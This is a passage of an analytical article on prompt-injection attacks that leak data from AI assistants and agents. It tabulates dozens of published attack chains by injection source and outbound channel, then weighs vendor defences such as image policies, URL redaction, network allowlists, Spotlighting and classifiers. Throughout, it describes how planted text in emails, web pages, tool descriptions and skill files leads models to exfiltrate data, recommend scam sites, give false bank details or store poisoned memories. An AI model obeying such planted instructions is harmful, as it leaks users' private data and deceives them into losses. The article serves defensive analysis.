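|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | ChatGPT | Pasted text | Image |
| Apr 2023 | Bing Chat | Web page | Clicked link |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Web page | Page request |
| Oct 2023 | ChatGPT with GPT-4V | Picture | Image |
| Nov 2023 | Google Bard | Document | Image |
| Dec 2023 | Writer.com | Web page | Image |
| Jan 2024 | Amazon Q | Document | Clicked link |
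| Apr 2024 | Google NotebookLM | Document | Image |
| Jun 2024 | GitHub Copilot Chat | Code file | Image |
| Aug 2024 | Google AI Studio | Document | Image |
| Aug 2024 | Microsoft Copilot | Email | Clicked link |
| Aug 2024 | Slack AI | Chat message | Clicked link |
| Aug 2024 | Chatbots in Slack* | Web page | Link preview |
| Oct 2024 | Mistral Le Chat | Pasted text | Image |
| Dec 2024 | Grok | Picture | Image |
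| Dec 2024 | Claude (iOS) | Not stated | Image |
| Feb 2025 | ChatGPT Operator | Ticket, issue or form | Typing into a page |
| Apr 2025 | WhatsApp connector | Tool description | Message to the attacker |
| May 2025 | GitLab Duo | Code file | Image |
| May 2025 | GitHub connector | Ticket, issue or form | Post the attacker can read |
| Jun 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak)* | Email | Image |
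| Jun 2025 | Atlassian connector | Ticket, issue or form | Post the attacker can read |
| Aug 2025 | Cursor with Jira | Ticket, issue or form | Page request |
| Sep 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Ticket, issue or form | Image |
| Oct 2025 | Comet (AI browser)* | Picture | Page request |
| Oct 2025 | Fellou (AI browser) | Web page | Page request |
| Nov 2025 | Google Antigravity, browser agent | Web page | Page request |
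| Nov 2025 | Google Antigravity, chat window* | Code file | Image |
| Jan 2026 | Superhuman | Email | Image |
| Jan 2026 | Claude Cowork | Skill file | File upload |
| May 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Skill file | Image |
| Jul 2026 | Claude | Web page | Page request |

The asterisks mark four debatable codings. Rehberger's post on link previews was about chatbots in Slack generally and named no product that had leaked data. EchoLeak, an attack by the security team Aim Labs, worked through a clicked link as well as an image. The Comet attack used text hidden in a screenshot of a web page, which could count as either a picture or a page. The report on Antigravity's chat window listed code comments, documentation and connected tools as possible sources. Coding all four the other way would still leave images and web pages in first place.

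The totals below group the channels into three families. "Tool" covers anything the agent's own software sends.

| Injection source | Image | Link or preview | Tool | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web page | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Ticket, issue or form | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Document | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Email | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Code file | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Picture | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Pasted text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
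| Skill file | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool description | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **5** | **11** | **32** |

Six of the 11 tool chains request a page. Two write a post that the attacker can read, one uploads a file, one types into a page, and one sends a message.

Two different chains drawn at random share an outbound channel about 29% of the time, while two chains with known injection sources share a source only about 10% of the time. Someone who has read about one attack is therefore much more likely to recognise how the data leaves in the next one than where the instructions come in.

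The number of kinds is less reliable. Seven of Rehberger's August 2025 disclosures describe a way for data to leak. Counting them would add three channels: a diagram, a DNS lookup and a network port that the agent opens for the attacker to connect to. There would then be 11 channels and ten sources, though the number of sources would probably grow too if the summaries named them.

### Published studies have not made this count

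No published study appears to have counted outbound channels across a set of attacks, although several have classified attacks in other ways. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It records how each attack got in and what it achieved, but has no column for how data got out. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks along nine dimensions, none of which is the outbound channel.

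*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. Its scheme for recording attacks has a return channel field with seven possible values. Five are web requests, DNS, email, posts on collaboration platforms and links that the user clicks. The other two are for attacks where nothing has to come back and attacks where the attacker reads the answer directly. The paper also names eight routes for text to enter, including email, web pages, tool output and messages from other agents.

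The lists have eight injection sources and five outbound channels, which would support the claim that there are fewer outbound channels, but they count categories and don't measure how often attackers use each one. McHugh gives the return channel for only four cases, and just two of those send data to an attacker's server, both through an image.

### The answer depends on the grain

McHugh's label for web requests covers both an image that the browser loads and a page that an agent fetches. If clicked links and link previews are included, 27 of the 32 chains use the same channel, a web request whose address carries the data. The other five use an upload, typing, a message and, in two cases, a post.

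Sources can be merged too. Every chain in the sample begins with untrusted content that the model reads, so under the broadest grouping there is one source and there are several channels, which reverses the claim. Chang and colleagues come close to this grouping. They classify sources as either trusted or untrusted, depending on the target system's own policy, so the same email could be trusted from a colleague but untrusted from a stranger.

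Using narrower categories raises both numbers. Support tickets, bug reports and sales enquiry forms could count as three sources. Images could count as two channels, because five of the 16 image chains sent the data through a site that the product had approved. Willison's own counting shows how easily the categories shift. In a June 2024 talk, Willison listed six products with the "exact same bug" of leaking through Markdown images, but one of them, Amazon Q, leaked through a clicked link.

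Even "data in the address" is an imprecise description, because the choice between addresses can also reveal data. Security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated this against Microsoft Copilot using an email with hidden text. Copilot looked up whether a company's quarterly earnings had passed a certain figure, then offered a link to one of two pages, depending on the answer. Neither address contained private data, but the attacker learned the yes-or-no answer from which page the user visited.

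A sensible rule for somebody fixing a product is to count two channels as one if a single fix would close both. By that rule, an image in the chat window and a link preview are separate channels, because a Content Security Policy can block the image but has no effect on the preview. A page request by the agent's software is a third channel.

The same rule gives a long list of sources. Keeping strangers' emails away from an assistant doesn't block instructions planted in web pages, and an assistant that reads neither may still read uploaded files. A filter that looks for planted instructions could cover every source at once, but it would miss some instructions. Counted this way, the claim that there are fewer outbound channels than sources holds well for an assistant that can only display text, where the channels are images, links, previews and perhaps diagrams. The claim is much weaker for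 an agent with a browser, a command line and permission to post.

### Why the channels cluster

Willison calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless", and in *The Summer of Johann* he writes that there are also many ways for malicious instructions to get in. If both are true, the clustering needs an explanation.

Part of the explanation is that stolen data has to end up somewhere the attacker can read, while planted text only has to reach the model. An attacker can't see most of what an assistant produces, such as a summary on Nadia's screen. The need for a readable destination makes channels scarcer than sources in principle, but the count can't be used to test this, because an attack that failed to deliver the data wouldn't be in the sample. It also suggests that the number of channels should grow as agents gain permission to write in shared places. Pull requests and support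 tickets both appeared as channels in 2025.

A second constraint is that few components send requests without anyone's approval. In an ordinary chat window, images are often the only ones that do. If that is why images dominate, attacks on chat windows should concentrate on one channel, and attacks on agents with tools should be more varied. The sample fits this pattern, since 16 of the 21 chains that send data out through a display use an image, while the 11 tool chains use five different channels. Attackers should also avoid channels that need the user's help, and only four of the 32 chains depend on the user clicking a link.

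Injection sources vary widely because people use assistants to read things, and anything an assistant reads can contain instructions. The 16 image chains start from at least eight kinds of source. An attacker may not need a whole document, since one customer's profile was enough in the NotebookLM attack. The 32 chains in the sample also understate this variety, because they omit several sources reported elsewhere. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions attacks that begin in the title of a pull request or in a file of rules for a coding assistant, and Brodt and colleagues include a calendar invitation and the last part of a web address.

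One of the odder injection sources is a tool's own description, which the model reads to learn how to use the tool. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), a user connects an assistant to both WhatsApp and an untrusted connector. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) explains that the connector offers a harmless tool, then changes its description after the user has approved it. The new description makes the assistant send the user's message history to the attacker's number over WhatsApp. Cursor showed an approval window, but a long run of blank space pushed the stolen history off the edge of the screen. Blocking outside images would not have helped, because the data left through WhatsApp itself.

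Researchers' habits also matter. Once sending data out through a Markdown image had worked on ChatGPT, it was the obvious thing to try on the next product. Rehberger reported the method to OpenAI in April 2023, and by October he was using it again with a new injection source. He put the instructions in a cartoon robot's speech bubbles and uploaded the picture to ChatGPT, as Willison (2023) describes in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. Willison was surprised that the Markdown image still worked.

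Rehberger found or helped to find 11 of the 32 chains, and PromptArmor at least five more. Without Rehberger's cases, images are still the most common channel, though they fall from 16 of 32 chains to nine of 21. At least seven other people or teams reported those nine, which suggests that his preferences don't explain the clustering. But most of them could have read about the technique before they tried it, which weakens this evidence.

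Habit and the shortage of automatic requests could each explain why so many leaks use images, so counting published attacks can't distinguish between them. Testing every possible channel in the same product would be more informative. Rehberger came close when he spent $500 testing Devin, a coding agent. He found that it could leak data through its browser, its command line and images, and that planted text could also make it open a port to the internet. ReLeak also used one source, an email, and three channels. A single capable agent can therefore have more outbound channels than the number of injection sources a researcher used.

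### What the sample leaves out

The tag covers only data theft. Willison (2026) has used the broader tag "prompt-injection" on 163 posts. Brodt and colleagues list 36 entries and don't give data theft as an outcome for 16 of them. Those 16 include a backdoor added to software, a transfer of cryptocurrency and the manipulation of smart-home devices.

The omitted attacks need a source but no outbound channel. Including them could add sources but would add no channels, so the sample probably understates the difference.

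The sample also omits some publicly disclosed thefts. Brodt and colleagues list CamoLeak, Reprompt and attacks on Notion AI and Google's Gemini Enterprise, none of which has a post under the tag. The latest tagged post is from 15 July 2026, so the sample also misses both Rovo attacks, CoSnitch, ReLeak and the leak through ChatGPT's package store. At least four of those five attacks had a route out through a tool or a sandbox.

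Unpublished attacks are a bigger gap. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that published attacks may be a biased sample, because capable attackers may never reveal what worked. Researchers want a demonstration that readers will understand at once, such as a stolen secret in a server log, while thieves would rather use a channel that nobody is watching. The full range of channels could therefore be wider than the published one, and counting disclosures cannot show by how much.

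Coding each chain once also hides some variety in both injection sources and outbound channels. GitLab Duo followed instructions in comments and descriptions as well as source code, but its injection source counts only as a code file. Copilot Cowork's images could load in Outlook as well as Teams, but they count as a single image channel.

### Have tools replaced images?

Sorted by date, the sample seems to show a sharp change.

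| Outbound channel | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Link or preview | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **10** | **12** | **4** |

Tools account for one of the 16 chains from 2023 and 2024, and for ten of the 16 since then. If the same 32 chains were divided at random between the two periods, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 tries. Rehberger's August 2025 disclosures are consistent with this increase. Of the seven that describe a leak, five involve a tool and four involve an image or a diagram, with two products counted in both groups.

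A bigger worry than chance is that the tag itself changed during the period. In June 2024, Willison wrote that he was tracking these leaks under a new tag, "markdown-exfiltration", a name that describes images and links in a chat window. A post from January 2025 still used that name. By June 2025 he was calling the tag "exfiltration-attacks", and the old tag's address now leads to the new one (Willison, 2025). The run of tool chains begins in February 2025, at about the time he adopted the broader name.

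Some of the shift could therefore come from what Willison chose to collect. The older part of the sample isn't limited to Markdown, since he tagged one early tool attack, the theft of email through ChatGPT plugins in May 2023. But the sample is missing other tool attacks. No post under the tag covers Morris II, a self-copying prompt from March 2024 that stole data and spread through the emails an AI assistant sent, though Brodt and colleagues include it.

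The products changed too. Few assistants in 2023 could browse, run code or post on a user's behalf, so researchers had few such tools to attack. As assistants gained these tools, we would expect more reported tool attacks even if each tool were no more likely to leak data than before. Showing that tools had become the riskier part would require a sample that includes products researchers tested without finding a leak.

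The sample can support the narrower conclusion that, since 2025, researchers have shown data leaving through tools in many products, by routes that were rare or absent in earlier posts. It doesn't show that images have become a less common channel, since two of the four chains from 2026 used an image, as did one of the ReLeak routes that Microsoft closed that autumn.

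## Why do vendors close the channel and not the source?

After Rehberger reported that data could leave a Microsoft product through Markdown images, Microsoft blocked that route and took similar steps against some untrusted links. Microsoft (2025) explains that the company tries to stop planted instructions from influencing its models but doesn't count on stopping all of them. It therefore designs its products so that even a successful injection should not harm the customer.

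Microsoft compares this to how programmers handle memory errors, a common kind of bug that can let an attacker take over a program. Programmers fix the errors they find and also build in protections that make the remaining ones hard to exploit.

### Code can check an address every time

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A deterministic defence works even though the model may answer the same request differently each time.

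In Nadia's case, a deterministic defence could be a rule that her chat window loads images only from her employer's website. Even if the stranger kept rewording the email and the model followed it every time, the program would check the site's name against its list, without having to interpret the email, and send no request. A developer can also test such a rule with a few dozen addresses and read the code to see why each one passed or failed.

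Enforcing a rule in code guarantees that the rule is followed, but data can still leak if the rule allows an unsafe destination. Superhuman's image policy worked as written, but emails still leaked through the Google Forms site, which the policy approved.

Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising hostile text, and Microsoft calls deterministic detection of injections an open research challenge. Nadia's genuine suppliers also write instructions, such as "please confirm by Friday" and "forward this to your accounts department". Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the reader wants done. Attackers can also avoid suspicious words. In Zenity's attack on Cursor, which began with a support email, the planted text called the target secret a "rotten apple". This disguise helps because, as Willison explains, models often refuse a plain request to steal an API key.

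Microsoft's own technique for separating trusted from untrusted text, called Spotlighting, shows why these defences are probabilistic. It has three versions:

- The software puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the untrusted text.
- It inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between every two words.
- It converts the whole text into an encoding such as base64, which the model can still read.

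In each version, the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked or encoded text. The marking or encoding helps the model tell the two kinds of text apart, but the defense still depends on the model following those instructions, and nothing in the software forces it to.

Microsoft also uses a classifier, a separate model trained to spot known kinds of injection before the main model answers. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that Aim Labs evaded Microsoft's classifier in January 2025, as the first stage of its attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

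### People want assistants to read strangers' text

A vendor could also close the source by keeping untrusted text away from the model. Cursor recommended something like this in its reply to Zenity. Cursor called the problem a known issue and told users to review each connector before installing it and use only those that access trusted content.

Willison objects that this condition is hard to remove because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In Zenity's attack, the agent was connected to the company's own Jira, which most programmers would trust. To follow Cursor's advice strictly, a programmer would have to keep the agent away from any ticket system that accepts outside mail. The advice could suit an agent that reads only its user's own code, but it would make a support assistant useless. It also leaves the user to work out what each connector might bring in.

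Nadia would have the same difficulty. She installed her assistant partly to read price lists from firms she had never dealt with, and a rule against strangers' emails would block those lists as well. If the rule blocked outside images instead, she would lose only some pictures.

Vendors also have more control over the display than over the model. GitLab Duo runs on Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork mostly does too, so GitLab and Microsoft have limited power to change how the model responds to planted text. But they write the code that displays or sends its answers. Changing that code can be quick, as with Continue's one-day repair.

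### Why a filter that stops 99% of attacks can fail

Willison considers 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. He was responding to an Economist article that argued developers should learn from Victorian engineers, who couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron and so built structures stronger than they should need to be. Willison agrees that models are unpredictable, but he doesn't think extra strength is the right approach to security, where, unlike in bridge building, an attacker searches for the weakest point.

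The arithmetic supports him if attackers can make many attempts with little effort. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. At that rate, someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 people can expect about 100 successes.

People who want to beat a defence make hundreds of attempts. Microsoft ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants tried to get injections past its defences. The published dataset contains over 370,000 prompts, roughly 460 per participant.

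Repeated attempts against a real target may be riskier, because a company might notice 69 strange emails to the same buyer and could block the sender after detecting just one. But an attacker can often practise on a private account with the same product, then send only the version that worked. A filter that catches 99% of attacks is more useful against people who copy a known attack and send it once. Google found crude attempts at theft on the public web, which suggests that such people exist.

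Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may output anything. A developer following this advice has to assume that the attacker wrote the assistant's whole answer, then check which addresses the chat window would request. A better filter helps, but on that assumption the developer still needs a rule. Microsoft's milder guidance for companies building on AI is to expect some injections to succeed, give agents only the few short-lived permissions they need, and combine probabilistic with deterministic defences.

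### How often do planted instructions still work?

Attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A static test replays a fixed collection of old attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the text until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including Spotlighting. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most had originally reported rates near zero. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google has also said that attackers increasingly use adaptive methods and that these make basic defences ineffective.

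Models have become much harder to manipulate since then. Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026) cites a test of prompt injection in coding from Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The testers made 200 attempts at each scenario, and adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result up to that time on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

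Later models continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic tested it as an agent in coding and computer use, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The card also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it only as more resistant to injection than Opus 5.

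Cheaper models matter too, because companies are likely to use them for high-volume work such as sorting incoming mail. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive tasks.

A rate of 0.41% is low, but it doesn't settle the argument with Willison, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.41% chance of success, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. At Opus 4.8's rate, the chance would be over 98%. The true chance for a typical scenario is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the scenarios that are easiest to break, and the others may withstand all 200 attempts. Even so, the fivefold improvement per attempt makes much less difference over many attempts.

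The figure also comes from coding tasks, so it doesn't show how often the same model would follow instructions in a supplier's email, or how another company's model would perform.

### Vendors combine several defences

The contrast between channel and source describes how vendors repair a reported leak better than it describes their whole strategy. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) sets out five defences for its Gemini assistant, in addition to training the model against attacks:

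1. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove the affected content before Gemini answers.
2. Extra instructions around the content remind the model to stick to the user's task.
3. A sanitizer refuses to display images from outside addresses, and Gemini replaces suspicious links with a notice.
4. Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
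5. Users receive a notice when one of the defences has stopped an attack.

Google's first two defenses work on the source, and only the third closes a channel. Google is more confident about the sanitizer, which is part of the third, than about the other defenses. It says EchoLeak's image attack is "not applicable to Gemini" because the sanitizer doesn't display external images, but says only that its classifiers help detect malicious instructions.

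Filtering links is less certain. Google uses Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, to decide which links to remove. An attacker's new website may not have a bad reputation yet, and a link to it could leak data as soon as the user clicks. A defence on the channel can therefore be probabilistic too, if it has to judge whether a site is dangerous.

OpenAI lets an agent load a web address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded it. The rule is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking user data through the address. OpenAI says the rule doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that the page contains no harmful instructions. It calls the rule one layer of defense, alongside model training, product controls, monitoring and continued testing.

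Microsoft also limits Copilot's use of private data and the actions it can take. An organisation can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which leaves less data to steal, whatever the model does. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft admits that this kind of approval step makes a product less convenient.

### What an attacker can do without an outbound channel

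The main objection to closing channels is that the model still follows the attacker's instructions. Embrace The Red reports that after Google fixed Colab's image leak, text planted in a notebook could still make the model talk like a pirate and display links, which an attacker could point at a scam.

#### False answers and phishing

Android Authority describes a demonstration in which the researcher Markopoulos gave Gemini an invisible instruction, and Gemini recommended a malicious website for buying a good, cheap phone. Google reportedly dismissed his report as not a security bug. No private data had left Gemini, but a user who trusted the recommendation could have lost money or typed a card number into the site.

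A false answer can cause harm without a link. Suppose Nadia's employer has blocked every outside address, and the stranger now emails an instruction for her assistant to report that a timber supplier has changed its bank account. When she asks where to send the 48,200 euros, the assistant gives her the stranger's account number, and she approves the payment through her bank.

An agent that can send messages can pass the deception on to other people. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that emails phishing links to the user's colleagues. These messages would pass a mail system's checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

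#### Changed memories

Some assistants save notes about the user and read them in later conversations. An attacker who can add to those notes can influence answers long after the page or email that carried the injection is gone.

CoSnitch, Varonis' attack on Microsoft's consumer Copilot, exploited a flaw of this kind. A user asks Copilot to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. Copilot saves the attacker's text to its memory and gives an ordinary summary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Varonis found that the saved text then applied to every later conversation. Changing a password or logging out of every session didn't remove it, because the attacker wasn't using a stolen login. The user had to delete the entry in Copilot's memory settings.

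In one test, the researchers made Copilot treat a known software vulnerability as harmless. An employee who relied on that answer might leave the software unpatched and give an attacker another way in. Varonis adds that a changed memory could make Copilot filter information, slant its answers, or forward what it writes. A saved instruction to forward what Copilot writes could leak nothing while every channel was closed, then start leaking data if Microsoft opened a new one.

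Varonis doesn't say whether Microsoft's patches also removed false memories that somebody had already planted. It has seen no evidence of real attacks.

#### Actions inside the product

An agent that can run commands may run an attacker's commands with the user's access, and so change a file or accept bad code. Narrower permissions and a request for approval before the action help prevent this. Both have to suit what the particular agent can do, so a vendor can't copy them between products as easily as a rule against outside images.

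### Is data theft the most important harm to stop?

Defenders of channel repairs can reply that these repairs stop the harm researchers demonstrate most often. Willison says the disclosure of sensitive data is the most common injection risk he has seen demonstrated, and Microsoft describes data theft as one of the most widely demonstrated impacts.

The list by Brodt and colleagues gives this claim some support, since 56% of its entries have data theft as an outcome. Closing every outbound channel would not stop the other 44%.

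In Google's search of the public web, pranks and attempts to influence an assistant's answers far outnumbered attempts to steal data. The search left out private email, where data theft may be more common.

Demonstrations also depend on what vendors accept as a vulnerability. Microsoft counts an injection as one only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. That policy is reasonable, since an injection that only changes the assistant's tone harms nobody. But it gives researchers a reason to look for leaks, and Google's reported response to Markopoulos gives them a reason not to spend much time on false recommendations. Leaks are also easier to repeat, because a researcher with a working image leak can quickly try it on other chatbots. As Microsoft points out, data theft applies to many products, whereas the possible unintended actions depend on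 what each product can do.

The number of demonstrations is therefore weak evidence of how much harm each kind of attack would cause. A better reason to stop theft first is that it's hard to reverse and easy to miss. Nadia can check a bank account number by phone before she pays, but she can't recall an email from an attacker's server, and she may never learn it was sent there. The changed memories in CoSnitch weaken this argument somewhat, because they were easy to miss too.

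How much closing the channels helps also depends on the product. For a chatbot that only displays text, it stops the attacks that need no mistake from the user, and most of the remaining attacks work only if someone believes a false answer. An agent that can make payments or change code can still do serious damage with every channel closed.

### A leak test can give the model credit for the application's work

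Closing a channel also makes the model's behaviour harder to measure from outside. Google's sanitizer, not the model, stopped image leaks in Gemini, as Checkmarx reported. Gemini models did leak data through images in Antigravity, which displayed them. A tester who watched only the server log while attacking Gemini might have concluded that the model had resisted the attack.

Counting only leaked data can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a tester sends the same 100 malicious emails to two assistants built on one model. In each assistant, the model follows the instructions 40 times and writes an image address containing private data. The first assistant loads outside images, so the tester's server receives private data 40 times. The second blocks them, so the server receives none. If the tester publishes 40% and 0% as the success rates of injection, the model in the second assistant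 looks far safer, although both assistants use the same one. A developer who chose it for that reason and gave it a tool for opening web pages could again lose data in 40% of attacks.

When an attack on Gemini fails to extract data, it can be hard to tell whether the model itself resisted the injection. Tenable observed that Google filtered images, sent links through a Google address and cut off suspicious answers, and that Gemini sometimes refused to respond when it detected an injection. Any of these defences could keep data from reaching an attacker. Only the refusal might reflect the model's own resistance, and even that could come from a separate classifier.

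A more informative test would separately record whether the model followed the planted text, whether it wrote an address or made a tool call containing private data, whether the software sent the request, and whether the data arrived. The test of AIRA, the research agent, came closer by examining the finished report and counting partial successes.

Tests can also overstate the risk to customers. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the production safeguards, which may stop some attacks, so the results reflect the model more than a finished product. A test of the model alone is useful to a developer building a new agent, but Nadia's employer needs to know how often data gets out of the complete assistant with its actual settings and tools.

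## How do the fixes work?

Most leaks so far happened because a program requested a URL that the model had written. A vendor can stop the program from making such requests, restrict which sites it can contact, or check each full URL before requesting it. Turning a feature off gives the strongest guarantee, but users lose the most functionality.

### Turning off images, diagram links and previews

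If a chat window never displays outside images, the browser doesn't request them. The renderer can leave the image out or show its address as ordinary text. An attacker can't get around this by finding an approved site that passes data on, because there are no approved sites. Users can't see any photographs, charts or logos from other websites.

Microsoft offers this fix as a setting in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* explains that an administrator can block all images and clickable links, and that users then see a short notice about their organisation's policy. The setting can't block images alone, so a company that wants its agents to cite sources with working links must also allow images, which are riskier.

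Diagrams need a separate fix. Microsoft made Copilot's diagrams non-interactive, which is a small loss for users because few people rely on links inside a flowchart. But that change wouldn't have stopped the leak in Cursor, whose diagrams sent out data through images, so a developer has to turn off both links and outside images.

To turn off link previews in Slack, a developer has to change two settings on each message, one for links to pages and one for links to images and other media. The example code from Embrace The Red turns off both, and readers lose only the preview card.

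### Limiting images to approved sites

A Content Security Policy can allow a chat window to load images only from approved sites. The browser applies the policy to every image on the page, whether it started as Markdown, HTML or part of a diagram.

The policy has separate rules for images, fonts, style sheets and other content, so a developer has to restrict each of them, as Rehberger's font attack on Copilot showed. Someone also has to maintain the list of allowed sites and remove any that the company no longer controls, because one unsafe site can undo the protection.

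Some vendors load images through a proxy, a server that fetches each image and passes a copy to the user. This hides the user's IP address but doesn't stop the data leak. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, says the same of any approved server that fetches content for the browser.

A proxy can weaken a security policy that approves it, because the browser will then load any picture the proxy fetches. The proxy therefore needs its own rule about which addresses to request. With that rule, it is more useful than the policy alone, because the vendor can check images for its website and phone apps in one place. However, the vendor has to pay for the extra traffic, and pictures may load more slowly.

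### Removing unapproved links from the answer

A security policy for images doesn't stop attacks that rely on the user clicking a link to an attacker's site, as the Slack AI attack did. A sanitizer can handle both images and links by removing unsafe addresses before the answer appears.

Salesforce uses this method in Agentforce. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, since 8 September 2025 an administrator has had to approve every outside site that the company's agents link to or call. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Agentforce's chat replaces each unapproved address with the text URL_REDACTED before the browser displays the answer. It does this in HTML and CSS as well as Markdown, so a background image can't carry data to an unapproved site either. It also prevents an attacker from covering the chat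 with a fake login screen loaded from an unapproved site.

Administrators approve sites in a list called Trusted URLs, which Salesforce also uses to build its Content Security Policy. Each entry sets which kinds of content the browser may load from that site, so an administrator can let an agent link to a supplier's website without letting the chat window load images from it. PromptArmor recommends blocking images from a site unless the company needs them, and avoiding broad entries that cover sites where anyone can publish.

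Most of the extra work falls to administrators, who have to list every feedback form, help page and outside service that an agent needs. TechNadu warns that a missing entry can disrupt the agent. Each entry applies across the company's whole Salesforce system, so agents may now be able to reach a site that someone approved years ago for a different purpose.

Choosing safe entries is difficult. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that this newer assistant redacts URLs by default, and that a company has to add sites such as Google Drive before the assistant can use their content. The example entry is docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, the service through which Superhuman leaked email. Unless Salesforce applies another check, an administrator who follows the example also lets the assistant link to a stranger's form.

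Redaction protects only what the user sees. PromptArmor notes that an agent's tool calls need other defences, such as asking a person for approval.

Glean makes an assistant for searching workplace documents. Its *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a policy that keeps a link if it came from a trusted tool, belongs to a trusted site or appeared in the user's message. For links from tools, an administrator can require either the full address or only the site to match. Suppose a trusted tool returns a supplier's product page and the model adds Nadia's price to the end of its address. The software would catch the change only if it compared full addresses.

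Glean is more lenient with links that users paste. If Nadia pasted one link to the stranger's website, Glean would trust other pages on that site too, including ones the model made up. Administrators can also record suspicious links without removing them, which helps an investigation but doesn't prevent the leak.

### Limiting an agent's network access

None of these display fixes restrict an agent that opens pages or runs commands on a server. To restrict one, the vendor has to control the agent's network connection.

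OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run tasks on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the settings as of May 2026. By default, the agent had no internet access while it worked. Before it started, setup scripts ran with full access so they could download the packages the task needed. This made the strict default more practical, though the agent couldn't look up a manual online during the task.

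A user who turns on internet access can allow every site, write a list from scratch or start from OpenAI's list of about 70 sites that programmers commonly download from. That list saves trial and error, but it includes large general-purpose sites such as google.com and github.com. OpenAI doesn't say whether entries cover subdomains. If entries do cover them, allowing google.com would also allow Google Forms.

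Users can also limit Codex to GET requests, which web software mostly uses to fetch things, and two similar types. This blocks POST requests, which are mostly used to send things. In OpenAI's own example of an attack, a bug report contains a command that sends the programmer's latest change to an outside server in a POST request, which the restriction would block. However, a GET request can still carry data in its address, which is how Nadia's price reached the stranger. The restriction therefore mainly limits how much an attacker can take at once, and it stops the agent from submitting forms or uploading its work.

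The network software can enforce this restriction only if it can read the requests. Codex also runs on programmers' own computers, where a local proxy handles its traffic. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex turns off a type of connection called SOCKS5 in the proxy's limited mode because the proxy can't tell what kind of request the encrypted traffic contains.

GitHub's Copilot agent has a firewall with a recommended allowlist, mainly of sites that supply software packages. *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (GitHub, 2025) describes how customers can add sites to the list, drop GitHub's recommendations or turn the firewall off. Customers can also approve a single folder on a site, which is useful when strangers can publish elsewhere on it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed change with the address and the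 command that tried to reach it. The warning can help a programmer notice an attack or a site that should be on the allowlist.

As of August 2026, GitHub applied its firewall only to programs that the agent started through its command line. Setup steps and connectors to other services could still reach any site, and GitHub warned that a sophisticated attack might get past the firewall.

Some experimental evidence supports putting controls here. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that site allowlists and redirect checks worked far better than defences in the prompt. It also found that splitting data across several requests could defeat simple checks on outgoing data. Splitting doesn't get past an allowlist, which blocks requests to unlisted sites however little data they contain.

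### OpenAI's check for public addresses

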